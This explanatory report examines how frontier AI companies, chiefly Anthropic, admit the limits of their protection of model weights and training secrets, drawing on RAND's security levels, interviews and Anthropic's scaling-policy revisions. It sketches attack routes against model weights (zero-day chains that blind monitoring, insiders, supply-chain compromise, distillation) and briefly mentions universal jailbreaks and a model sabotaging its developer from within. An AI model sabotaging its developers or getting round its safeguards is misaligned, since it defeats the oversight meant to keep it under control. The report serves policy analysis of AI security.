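# What leaders of frontier AI companies say about the limits of their own security

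## What AI companies have to protect, and how protection is graded

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train some of the most capable AI models of their time. These models are expensive to make but cheap to run once someone has a copy, so they attract thieves ranging from lone hackers to the intelligence services of large states. Heads and security chiefs of some of these companies have said publicly that their companies could not keep out the most capable of these thieves.

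Much of the vocabulary for discussing such statements comes from RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) draws on interviews with about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government to work out who might steal a model, how, and what it would take to stop them.

### Weights and algorithmic secrets

A trained model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which embody most of what the company paid for in computing time, data and research. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Someone who steals the file avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs to know the model's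 architecture, the layout of the network, but the file may reveal some of that.

Once someone else has a copy of a model, its maker also loses control of that copy. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's study, pointed out in Rodriguez and Harris's podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024) that a company cannot monitor a copy running on someone else's machines, and that further training can remove the model's refusals to help with dangerous requests.

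The size of a model's weights helps the defender. Frontier weights already ran to terabytes in 2024, and RAND expected them to grow. At one megabyte a second, a single terabyte takes more than eleven days to copy out, which gives a security team time to notice. But a company cannot simply keep the weights offline, because a model earns money only while it is loaded on machines that serve customers. RAND lists five settings that need protection: training, research, the company's internal use, the public service, and installations that a separate organisation runs for itself. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on the highest grade of security, added laptops to the list in a talk, Thiergart (2025), *Security*, saying that some researchers still had weights on theirs.

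Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods that make a model better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the weights study, lists network designs, ways of cleaning data, techniques for improving a model after its main training, and methods for running it faster. Some of these fill tens of thousands of lines of code and would be awkward to steal. Others amount to a few sentences, or in Thiergart's phrase "a couple lines of code", but can still be valuable. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

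A company cannot keep such knowledge in one place. It is recorded in code, design documents, chat messages and slides, and the people who need it for their work remember it even after they move to another company.

A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but they are only one model, and newer models will overtake it. A stolen method can't be run by itself, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that learned the technique before it was published could have made each of its own models much more usable. Using a stolen method takes chips, data and engineers, so the same secret may be worth a great deal to one buyer and very little to another. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods that produced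 them.

### Distillation and open release

Much of the recent argument about stolen AI concerns distillation rather than either of these thefts. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely distil their own models to get smaller, cheaper versions, but illicit distillers pose as customers to collect answers from another company's model. Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives about similar conduct by DeepSeek, according to the law and policy site Just Security. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report which found that much of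 China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

Anthropic's account describes distillation, which gives the attacker an imitation of the model, not a copy of its weight file. The defences are identity checks and software that looks for thousands of accounts asking variations of one question. RAND counts distillation as one way to obtain a model, since a good enough imitation serves some of the same purposes. But a company could protect its files very well and still suffer distillation on a large scale, so the number of fake accounts is poor evidence of how well it guards the weights.

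Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that these developers then lose control of the weights, and RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies after that. The 2023 leak of Meta's first Llama model comes close to this case because, according to Nevo, Meta was giving the weights to nearly anyone who asked and planned to publish them anyway. A developer that publishes its weights may still want to keep its training methods secret.

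### Ways in

RAND catalogued 38 ways to steal a company's model weights, from guessing a password to seizing a data centre by military force. A strong defence against one does not make up for a weak defence against another, and Nevo called security "roughly a weakest link kind of game".

A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists when an attacker uses it. When RAND wrote its report, a single zero-day sold for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. States have other sources of zero-days. For instance, Chinese law requires people who find flaws to report them to the government before telling the product's maker.

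An insider is someone with legitimate access who misuses it, for money, out of conviction or under threat. Nevo used an example to show how quickly the risk grows as more people get access. If a company gives 50 people full access to its weights and is 98 per cent sure of each, the chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent. The 98 per cent is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes the 50 people act independently, but it shows why security specialists care so much about how many people have access.

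In a supply-chain attack, the intruder corrupts something that the target buys or downloads. In the SolarWinds operation, which Nevo said was probably the work of a Russian espionage group, hackers planted a backdoor in one firm's software updates. Some 18,000 organisations installed it, and the hackers then chose more than 200 of them to exploit, including Microsoft and the Pentagon. AI developers have particular reason to worry about such attacks because they build on a lot of other people's code. Nevo considered machine-learning software "shockingly insecure" even by the industry's usual standards.

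### RAND's five levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation, then defined a security level (SL) to match each class. The figures below are rough upper bounds for each class.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by better hackers | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 |
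| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking services | 100, from several trades | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

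Insiders fit the third row awkwardly because they have far less money and hacking skill than a syndicate but far more access. RAND put them there because defending against them costs about as much as defending against a syndicate.

The budgets also understate states' resources, because they cover only one operation. A state service starts that operation with tools and networks built over decades, legal cover for its staff, and the power to intercept communications. The most capable countries can run more than a hundred fourth-class operations a year. Nevo compared the fourth class to a country's regular army and the fifth to its special forces, which a government reserves for a handful of targets.

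Even the top grade, SL5, does not guarantee protection. RAND defines it as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most such operations, and judged in 2024 that nobody could yet build one. Specialists have since begun to turn SL5 into detailed requirements in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three.

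RAND's experts largely agreed about the first two security levels, where attacks are common and well documented, but disagreed widely about the last two. Some thought the measures for SL3 would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Nevo considered the evidence clear that standard industry practice is not enough, but he also thought it overstated to say that no system could seriously hinder such an operation, since states have sometimes failed to get secrets they wanted.

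The staffing figures are also dated. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that AI is changing the speed, scale and economics of cybersecurity for both attackers and defenders. Ten people with current models may manage what once took a larger team, so the table is a better guide to how far apart the classes are than to actual headcounts.

Everything above concerns model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel scale for algorithmic secrets, using the same five attackers, and a company can be at different levels on the two scales. The upper levels of the second scale intrude much further into ordinary working life. Measures at the fifth level include a ban on remote work, travel restrictions and on-site living quarters.

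### One company, two attackers

A company that has done what RAND lists for SL3 keeps its weights on a few central servers. Researchers reach the model through a program designed to make copying the weights difficult. Staff log in with physical security keys, the company installs updates quickly, and software monitors for unusual activity. An intruder has to get through two independent layers of defence.

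The first attacker is a criminal gang with ten people, several months and a million dollars. It collects passwords through fake login pages, but they are useless without the security keys. The company has also patched the well-known software flaws, so the gang spends a large part of its budget on a zero-day, a previously unknown flaw, in a web browser and uses it to take over an engineer's laptop. From there it can reach the program that controls access to the weights, but it needs another unknown flaw to get past it. Even then, it has to copy out terabytes of data without being caught by the monitoring software. The gang could succeed, but it can afford few attempts and will probably fail.

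The next attacker is a state intelligence service with a hundred people, a year and a stock of zero-days, which are flaws that nobody has reported. RAND compares an attacker with 2 zero-days to one with 50. The second can use one on the laptop, another on the program guarding the weights and a third on the monitoring software, so that no alarm sounds while it copies the file out in small pieces. Quick patching doesn't protect against unreported flaws. The security keys still defeat the fake login pages, but the service could instead, for example, threaten an engineer's family or get its own agent hired.

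Defences that do not rely on sound software keep their value. Limiting the number of copies of the weights and the number of people with access still helps, because it leaves the service fewer places to start. A cap on outgoing data also helps if the company builds it into hardware, because a software flaw alone cannot then lift it, though RAND's experts disagreed strongly about how much such caps achieve and what they cost. RAND's list for SL4 includes such a cap, four independent layers of defence instead of two, and confidential computing, which protects the weights even while chips are working with them. For SL5, the number of layers rises to eight, and weights that customers are not using sit on a network with no outside connection.

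If the service wanted a training method instead of the weights, it could get it without breaking into the servers. It might learn enough from a friendly conversation at a conference, from a former employee or, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, from a glimpse of a screen. A cap on outgoing data would not prevent any of these leaks.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Companies keep the details of their defences private because a list of gaps would help attackers. Successful state operations also tend to stay hidden. The SolarWinds intruders were inside their targets for about 14 months before anyone caught them, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the public never heard about the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of. The absence of a known theft is therefore weak evidence of safety. Much of what the public can know comes from the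 people in charge of the defence, who are well informed but also have commercial interests. Both facts matter when judging what outsiders can learn from these people's statements that the defence is not enough.

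## What company heads and security chiefs have said in public

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive and co-founder of Anthropic, told a public meeting at the Council on Foreign Relations that spies were after his industry's training methods and might already be getting them. The council's president, Michael Froman, had asked what was in the AI policy plan that Anthropic had recently presented to the White House. Amodei listed six items. Industrial espionage was third, after keeping advanced chips from China and having the government test models for dangerous abilities.

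In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that some algorithmic secrets are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was "sure that there are folks trying to steal them" and added that "they may be succeeding". He said Anthropic was taking its own steps, but that companies needed "more help from the U.S. government" to defend themselves.

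Amodei was sure that people were trying to steal such secrets, but said only that they "may" be succeeding. He described no incident and accused nobody directly, although he had just mentioned China's record of large-scale industrial espionage. He did not mention model weights in this answer. He also did not explain whether the $100 million referred to the cost of discovering such a secret, the value of the computing it saves, or the price a rival would pay for it.

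Techzine's news story about the event, *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies*, dropped some of this caution. It left out the dollar figure and reported that Amodei assumed spies had already succeeded, so someone who read only that story would think he had announced a theft.

He raised another kind of theft later in the same answer. If American companies build data centres in countries with "divided loyalties", he said, the host government could "literally just abscond with a datacenter". A government that seized the building would not need to hack in from outside, but it would still have to get past any protection on the weights inside the machines.

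### Amodei in 2023

Amodei had already told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that someone might steal AI models. He was testifying under oath, mostly about biological weapons. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), his first recommendation was that the United States secure its AI supply chain. He said that chain included chipmaking equipment, chips, and the models on the servers of "companies like ours".

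Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Senator Josh Hawley that a company has to keep its finished systems on some machine, and that a thief could "in theory" take them from there. When Hawley asked whether the country should restrict components made in China, Amodei said he knew little about that and worried more about what might leave the United States. He was concerned that a company could spend millions of dollars, and one day billions, training a system that a state, a criminal or a rogue organisation then stole. His testimony left open how well Anthropic could prevent such a theft.

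In August 2023 Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, asked Amodei whether Anthropic's security could keep a dedicated state attacker away from the weights of Claude 2, a model it had launched the month before. "It depends how dedicated," Amodei said. He thought Anthropic's security was far better than that of most companies with 150 people, but said that if stealing the weights were a state's top priority, "they would succeed."

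In the same answer, Amodei said that Anthropic's head of security, who had previously worked on Google's Chrome browser, liked to ask how much a successful attack would cost. One of the company's goals was to make an attack cost more than training one's own model, but Amodei volunteered that "we're not there yet". He did not present the goal as a guarantee, since a thief without the talent to train a good model might still prefer to steal one. On the other hand, an attack can cause a diplomatic row, and it uses up hacking resources that are scarce even for a state.

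This goal can be roughly quantified. When Patel suggested that models such as Claude 2 cost about $100 million to train, Amodei agreed that this was broadly the right order of magnitude. On RAND's scale, a standard state operation has up to $10 million to spend and a top-priority one up to $1 billion. Stealing the weights for $100 million would be too expensive for a standard operation but affordable for a top-priority one. So even a company that met the goal would have had to give Patel much the same answer as Amodei did.

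The goal gets harder to meet as models become more expensive. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei estimated that the cost of building a model of a given ability falls about fourfold a year, while what companies are willing to spend rises about tenfold. If a model costs $100 million to train, a rival could build its equal a year later for about $25 million, so an attack on it would need to cost only slightly more than that to not be worthwhile. But by then the company may be guarding a new model that cost $1 billion, and an attack on that model would have to cost ten times as much as the original goal required.

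The comparison also assumes that the thief could train a model itself. A state that can't get enough chips can't do that, and may want to steal a model even at a very high price. Amodei has argued for years that the United States should keep China from getting enough chips.

Patel also asked how Anthropic had kept its designs from leaking when its competitors had been less successful. Amodei said that in the previous few months Anthropic had started telling staff about a given compute multiplier only if they needed it for their work. Compute multipliers are the company's term for methods that make training more efficient and so have the same effect as more computing power. He said a very small number of people could still leak all the secrets, and a larger number could leak one. He compared this to how intelligence agencies and resistance cells work, and he encouraged other companies to adopt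 it. If a company has 1,000 people and all of them know every secret, he said, "I guarantee you have a leaker", and he guaranteed a spy as well.

He told Patel that some of these secrets were complicated and others were "like a one line equation". So he had already made the point that something very valuable can be very short before he spoke of a few lines of code in 2025. In these earlier answers he talked about what companies should do, and did not ask the government for help as he later did.

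### Holding off a state for two years

Jordan Schneider interviewed Amodei for ChinaTalk in early 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, a model that alarmed many people in Washington because it came close to the best American ones. Schneider brought up Amodei's remarks to Patel and asked what would happen to the leading companies' advantage if a state could steal whatever it wanted most.

Amodei's reply depends on his reason for wanting a lead, which is to give American companies time for safety work. He thinks the United States could get at most about two years ahead of China. With that lead, he told Schneider, they might spend six months making sure their systems are safe and still be ahead. If the two countries were level, neither could risk slowing down. A stolen model would close the gap at once, so for this purpose a company has to protect its best models from theft by a state for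 about two years, and what happens to them afterwards matters less.

He called that "quite challenging. But it's possible." He said companies would need help from the American government, with its counter-intelligence services, and from the models themselves, which he expected to become good at cybersecurity and help defend the companies that made them.

This is consistent with "They would succeed", though it sounds more hopeful. In 2023 he was describing Anthropic's own defences at the time against a state that wanted the weights above all else, while in 2025 he was describing what might become feasible, for a limited period, if Anthropic received effective help that it did not yet have.

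Schneider said the government's protection seemed tough to rely on, since Chinese hackers had got into the emails of Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, and could listen in on American phone calls. Before Amodei could answer, Schneider also asked how much a thief would need to know to make good use of stolen weights, and Amodei answered only that question. Running a stolen model is "not that difficult", he said, but using it to develop the next model is "substantially more difficult", because its makers have tuned it for their own machines.

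### Amodei's writing in 2026

In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 38-page essay on the dangers of powerful AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In one part, he proposes five defences against authoritarian governments that might use AI to seize power. The first is to stop selling chips and chipmaking tools to China, which he calls "perhaps the most important single action we can take". None of the five is about preventing theft from AI companies.

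Amodei also writes in the essay that a sufficiently powerful AI could probably "compromise any computer system in the world", which would include AI companies' own servers. In a footnote he adds that if one country has the strongest AI, other countries will not be able to defend themselves against it. If he is right, the help from models that he was counting on in early 2025 works only while the defender has the better model, and an attacker who stole that model would have an equal one.

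In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, he called for a law to protect model weights. He thinks the United States should regulate the most advanced models much as it regulates aircraft. Their developers would need "strong security standards that protect their model weights". They would also have to test their defences regularly by staging attacks on themselves, and "work with the government to defend against major threat actors". In March 2025 he had asked the government to help companies, but this proposal would also place duties on them, including Anthropic. He does not say in the essay how strong the standards should be, what the government would contribute, or how close Anthropic already comes to meeting them.

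Amodei expected people to doubt his motives. He writes that some in the industry blame public worry about AI on poor marketing, and replies that he has a duty to be open about the risks. The day his essay came out, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own position, or was using frightening scenarios to sell its products.

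His next statement came in late July 2026, during an argument about Chinese models that anyone can download. One of them, Kimi K3, had unsettled Silicon Valley because it came close to American models at a fraction of the cost. Dozens of technology companies, including Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed an open letter against restrictions on such models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) described Anthropic as the most prominent company that had not signed. Amodei then wrote on Anthropic's website that it had never advocated a ban. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models.

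At the Council on Foreign Relations sixteen months earlier, his three security requests had been chips, testing and help against espionage. By July 2026, distillation had replaced espionage. In the post he quotes Vice President JD Vance's warning that authoritarian regimes have "stolen and used AI", but he writes nothing about break-ins at American companies or how well Anthropic could withstand one. There is little to infer from this, because he was answering people who accused him of wanting to ban open models, and distillation was already part of that dispute. Less than two months before, he had also proposed a legal duty to protect weights.

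### Anthropic's security chief

Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, said in an interview for VentureBeat's late 2023 article *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that he spent "almost half" of his time thinking about how to protect the single file that holds Claude's weights. Anthropic also put more of its security resources into protecting that file than into anything else. Clinton had joined nine months earlier after eleven years at Google, so he is presumably the security chief whose thinking about the cost of an attack Amodei had described to Patel.

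Clinton said that Anthropic worried much more about a powerful model reaching someone who would misuse it than about losing valuable intellectual property, though he knew some people assumed that intellectual property was what he was guarding. The attackers he had in mind included criminals and terrorist groups as well as states. Amodei's emphasis was different in March 2025, when he spoke of industrial espionage and estimated what the secrets were worth. They may have differed because Amodei was discussing training methods, while Clinton was discussing weights, which a thief can misuse at once.

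He said the industry had too few security engineers, and he couldn't hire specialists in AI security because none existed yet. New chips and clusters arrived so often that what was true one month had completely changed by the next. He expected attackers to find software flaws far more easily within a year or two, so everyone would have to install patches daily instead of monthly. He also had to protect the weights, he added, without slowing researchers down.

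Clinton did not say that a state would get through, but Sella Nevo of RAND went further in the same article, warning that the industry was "not on track to protecting these weights sufficiently" against the attackers it would face in a few years. That Clinton spent half his time on one file is good evidence of what Anthropic cared about, but outsiders can learn little from it about how safe the file was. Clinton later became the company's deputy chief information security officer, the title given for him in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online critique to which he added a note.

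### OpenAI, Meta and the case for openness

OpenAI described its precautions in October 2023, shortly before a British government summit on AI safety. VentureBeat quoted the company as saying it was "continuing to invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" to protect its unreleased weights. It shared those weights only with its partner Microsoft. Other organisations could use its most capable models only over the internet, which left the weights and the source code under OpenAI's control. Meta had made a similar commitment to secure the weights of its unreleased frontier models and restrict them to staff "whose job function requires" access.

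Both companies described their security measures without estimating which attackers those measures would stop. They conceded only that someone might want the weights. In its later complaint to Congress about distillation by DeepSeek, OpenAI admitted a loss but not a break-in.

It would be wrong to rank these companies' security by how much they admit, because a company that says nothing about its weaknesses may be just as exposed as one that discusses them on podcasts. Amodei told Patel that a company might keep quiet because so much security work has to stay secret. He said AI companies compete to publish the best safety research, which helps them recruit, but secrecy prevents them from competing over security in the same way. He hoped that people would learn to judge companies by their leaks, and that researchers who care about safety would avoid the ones that let secrets out.

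Some people in the industry think guarding weights is the wrong aim. William Falcon, who runs the software company Lightning AI, told VentureBeat that it was "too late" to worry about leaks, because people already knew how to train models and many weights were free to download. Nicolas Patry, an engineer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, argued that software becomes secure when anyone can inspect it. Clinton partly agreed. He said the open models of the day did not pose the biggest risks that concerned him, and he thought governments should start by regulating frontier models. He and the critics disagreed mainly about whether the most powerful models would be dangerous enough to need guarding.

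### What the statements concede

The table shows which of four admissions each speaker or company made. A dash means the admission does not appear in the remarks described above.

| Who and when | A target for thieves | Perhaps robbed already | Unable to stop a state | In need of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Senate hearing, July 2023 | Yes | – | – | Wants the US to secure the supply chain |
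| Amodei, interview with Patel, August 2023 | Yes | – | Yes, if it is the state's top priority | – |
| OpenAI, company statement, October 2023 | Implied | – | – | – |
| Meta, company commitment, 2023 | Implied | – | – | – |
| Clinton, press interview, late 2023 | Yes | – | – | Only in hiring |
| Amodei, interview with Schneider, early 2025 | Yes | – | Hard for two years, but possible with help | Yes, from government and from AI models |
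| Amodei, foreign-policy talk, March 2025 | Yes | "May be" | – | Yes, from government |
| Amodei, essay, June 2026 | Implied | – | – | Wants a legal duty to work with government |
| Amodei, post on open models, July 2026 | By distillation | – | – | Wants a crackdown on distillation |

Only the talk of March 2025 has an entry under "perhaps robbed already", and Amodei did not say why he thought thefts might already have happened. He may have had something specific in mind that he couldn't discuss, but an exchange with Patel in 2023 suggests a more general reason. Patel pointed out that technology companies with ordinary security seemed to survive, and that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase still had its bitcoin. Amodei replied that there might be many attacks nobody knew about, "where things are stolen and then silently used". He mentioned hackers who had recently read senior American officials'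 email through Microsoft, and concluded that when something is valuable enough, someone steals it. A person who believes this would say that thieves "may be succeeding" even without evidence of a particular theft.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) offers a weak hint in the same direction. It attributes Chinese developers' success in staying close behind American ones to their talent, their use of loopholes in the export controls, and large-scale distillation. The explanation does not include break-ins or stolen code. If Anthropic knew of a theft that had helped a Chinese rival, this would have been a natural place to mention it. However, the company could have failed to notice a theft, or had reasons to keep quiet about one.

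The plainest admission in the table, that a determined state would succeed, is also one of the oldest. Amodei made it to Patel about Claude 2, when Anthropic had about 150 people. By the end of 2023 it had roughly 300, and its defences have changed since. In early 2025, about eighteen months after he spoke to Patel, Amodei described the company's security to Schneider using the tiers of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. He said Anthropic was at the second tier, with security that was "strong but relatively ordinary" for a technology company. The third tier is meant to stop capable attackers other than states, and only the fourth and fifth are meant to stop states.

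## What the companies concede in policies, risk reports and securities filings

The security tiers that Amodei described to Schneider come from Anthropic's written policies, which list the attackers the company tries to stop. These policies are better evidence of what the company concedes than interviews are, because Anthropic's board approves changes to them, staff can report violations, and critics can compare versions word by word.

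Companies usually concede the limits of their security by excluding some attackers. A company writes that its defences should stop certain attackers and lists others as "out of scope", meaning that it makes no promises about them. An exclusion alone could mean that the company is unable to stop those attackers, believes they could do little harm with a stolen model, or would rather not answer for them, so the reason it gives matters as much as the exclusion. Excluded attackers may still meet resistance, because most measures that stop a criminal gang will at least slow down a state.

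### The attackers ASL-3 leaves out

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) began in September 2023 as a commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Until February 2026, Anthropic had to move a model to a stronger set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), when it could no longer rule out that the model had a particular dangerous ability. ASL-2 security had to stop most opportunistic attackers. A model needed ASL-3 security if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

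In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic defined ASL-3 security as being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Those attackers include politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, some employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. The definition excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, whether through a new combination of software flaws or by compromising an insider. It also excludes about ten other organisations with the resources or backing of a state that can build such attacks from zero-days (previously unknown flaws).

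Whether Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard covers an attack depends more on the kind of operation than on the kind of attacker. The standard should protect against a foreign intelligence service that sends the same infected document to thousands of companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't promise that the standard will stop the same service from breaking in after spending a year studying its engineers and saving an unreported software flaw to use against them.

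Anthropic's stated reason was that further testing should confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". On this view, a state with its own weapons scientists gains little from a model whose main danger is that it can teach beginners. This reasoning concerns how much protection the model needs and leaves open whether Anthropic could have provided more.

The reasoning also covers only catastrophic harm. The policy does not address the possibility that a state might use stolen weights to avoid the cost of training or to catch up in AI research, which is closer to what Amodei warned about at the Council on Foreign Relations. It also sets no separate standard for protecting training methods, such as the few lines of code that Amodei valued at $100 million, because ASL-3 security concerns weights.

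The exclusions had practical consequences because Anthropic had attached penalties to failure. If it could not give a model the ASL-3 security it needed, it had to find an interim measure of equal strength, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If it couldn't do that either, it had to delete the weights. It also could not train another model of equal or greater ability until the security was in place. Each exclusion removed one way to incur these penalties. By excluding an attacker, Anthropic therefore both conceded a limit and relaxed its own obligations, and a reader can't easily tell which it had in mind.

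### The change of May 2025

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 14 May 2025, six weeks after version 2.1. The two differ mainly in a footnote about insiders. In March, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In May, it promised controls against "basic" insider risk and excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, which it defined as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The definition depends on access rather than skill, so an engineer who can log in to those systems counts as sophisticated even if she knows nothing about hacking.

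The table shows how Anthropic treated each kind of attacker in three successive documents. The last column comes from its *Risk Report*, published in February 2026.

| Attacker | Version 2.1, March 2025 | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Risk Report, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups, activist hackers, corporate spies | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| State programmes using broad, untargeted methods | Covered | Covered | Not mentioned |
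| State programmes that target Anthropic | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| About ten non-state groups with a state's resources | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Staff with no access to systems that process weights | Covered | Covered, unless a state has compromised them | Covered |
| Staff with such access, or the right to request it | Covered, unless highly sophisticated and working for a state | Excluded | Excluded |

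The May change mainly excluded engineers with access who might steal the weights for their own reasons, or for a criminal gang or a competitor. In March Anthropic had promised to guard against most of these engineers. The change made little difference for employees working for a foreign state, because Anthropic had already excluded state programmes that reach it through "insider compromise".

Anthropic still gives its reasons in the change log of the current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). On weapons, it feared that large numbers of people might get hold of a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's refusals on almost any subject, than through theft. It added that employees did not change this risk much, because relatively few of them could steal the weights. On AI research, it worried about a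 model sabotaging the company from within, which generally does not depend on anyone stealing the weights.

The argument about weapons works if the thief keeps the model to himself. But an engineer who posts the weights online, or sells them to someone who does, gives everyone a permanent copy without safeguards, whereas a company can usually fix a jailbreak once it learns of it. The argument about research seems weaker. A rival laboratory would like to run thousands of copies of a model that can replace a junior researcher, and stealing the weights is one way to get such a model.

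Eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it put under ASL-3. Some critics suspected that the company had found it could not meet the March wording. No earlier model had required ASL-3, so the change cannot have hidden an existing breach, but it made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic first had to meet it. Outsiders could not check whether Anthropic would have met the March wording.

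### Whether cloud companies' staff count as insiders

Other companies own most of the machines that run Claude. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the model in their own data centres for customers, and Google also competes with Anthropic. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that this arrangement breached Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

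Habryka began with the attackers that ASL-3 covers, which include corporate espionage teams. He argued that if a senior executive at one of the three cloud companies ordered such a team to take Claude's weights, the team could get almost unlimited physical access to a machine running the model. It could change the access logs, or redirect a new copy of Claude to a different machine. He concluded that a competent team would probably succeed, because it is extremely difficult to keep secrets on a computer from someone who can take it apart. He did not believe that Amazon or Google belonged among the ten or so excluded groups with a state's resources, because many other organisations could do the same.

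He thought such a theft unlikely. He put the chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team at about 50 per cent, and the chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk in the following year at about 6 per cent. He compared the scandal that would follow to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. He complained that the policy promised something Anthropic was not doing, but he did not call the company's use of these data centres especially reckless.

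Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied that the company extended ASL-3 protections to all its cloud deployments without exception, but that he could not discuss particular partners. He later told Habryka by email that the May change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was out of scope. He read "insider" as anyone with authorised access, including people at other firms, and cited a definition from the US government's cybersecurity agency. He thought it made practical sense to treat such people as one group, because they are hard to defend against and a company has its own reasons to keep their number small.

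Habryka said that he had asked between five and fifteen people, many with some background in security, and that they took "insider" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that the exclusion covered perhaps 50 to 100 people on his reading of the policy and 2,000 to 3,000 on Karnofsky's. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. But the policy defines a sophisticated insider by access to *systems that process* the weights, and far more people can reach those systems than have permission to handle the weights.

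Karnofsky then accepted that he had been thinking of authorised access to the weights, and said he did not know why the policy used different words. This changed the defence, because if cloud staff without that authority are not sophisticated insiders, ASL-3 has to stop them. His impression was that it did, though he said the decision was not his and he had not followed every detail of how Anthropic checked its partners' security.

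Another participant pointed to Nitro, the system on which Amazon runs its cloud servers. Amazon designed it so that no employee, however senior, has any way to read a customer's data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in that design. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success, and that Anthropic had published a paper on what data centres would need to resist them. The Nitro evidence is good, but it concerns only one of the three companies, and it is more reassuring about a rogue employee than about a company that decides to break into its own machines.

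The exchange showed how much an admission can depend on one undefined word, though neither side could settle whether the weights were safe. Two Anthropic employees pointed to the same exclusion, and one later found that he had read it differently from how the company had written it. Karnofsky said he would push for clearer text, and that the policy probably contained too much specific detail. Anthropic rewrote the policy three months later and dropped the detailed lists. But in the February Risk Report, it again defined sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights", without saying whether people at cloud companies count.

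### From a requirement to a recommendation

Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, also changed Anthropic's commitment on theft by states. Version 2.2 required at least ASL-4 security, which Anthropic described as protection against theft "by state-level adversaries", for any model able to speed up AI progress dramatically. Anthropic had not yet worked out what ASL-4 would involve, but had committed to having it in place before training or releasing such a model.

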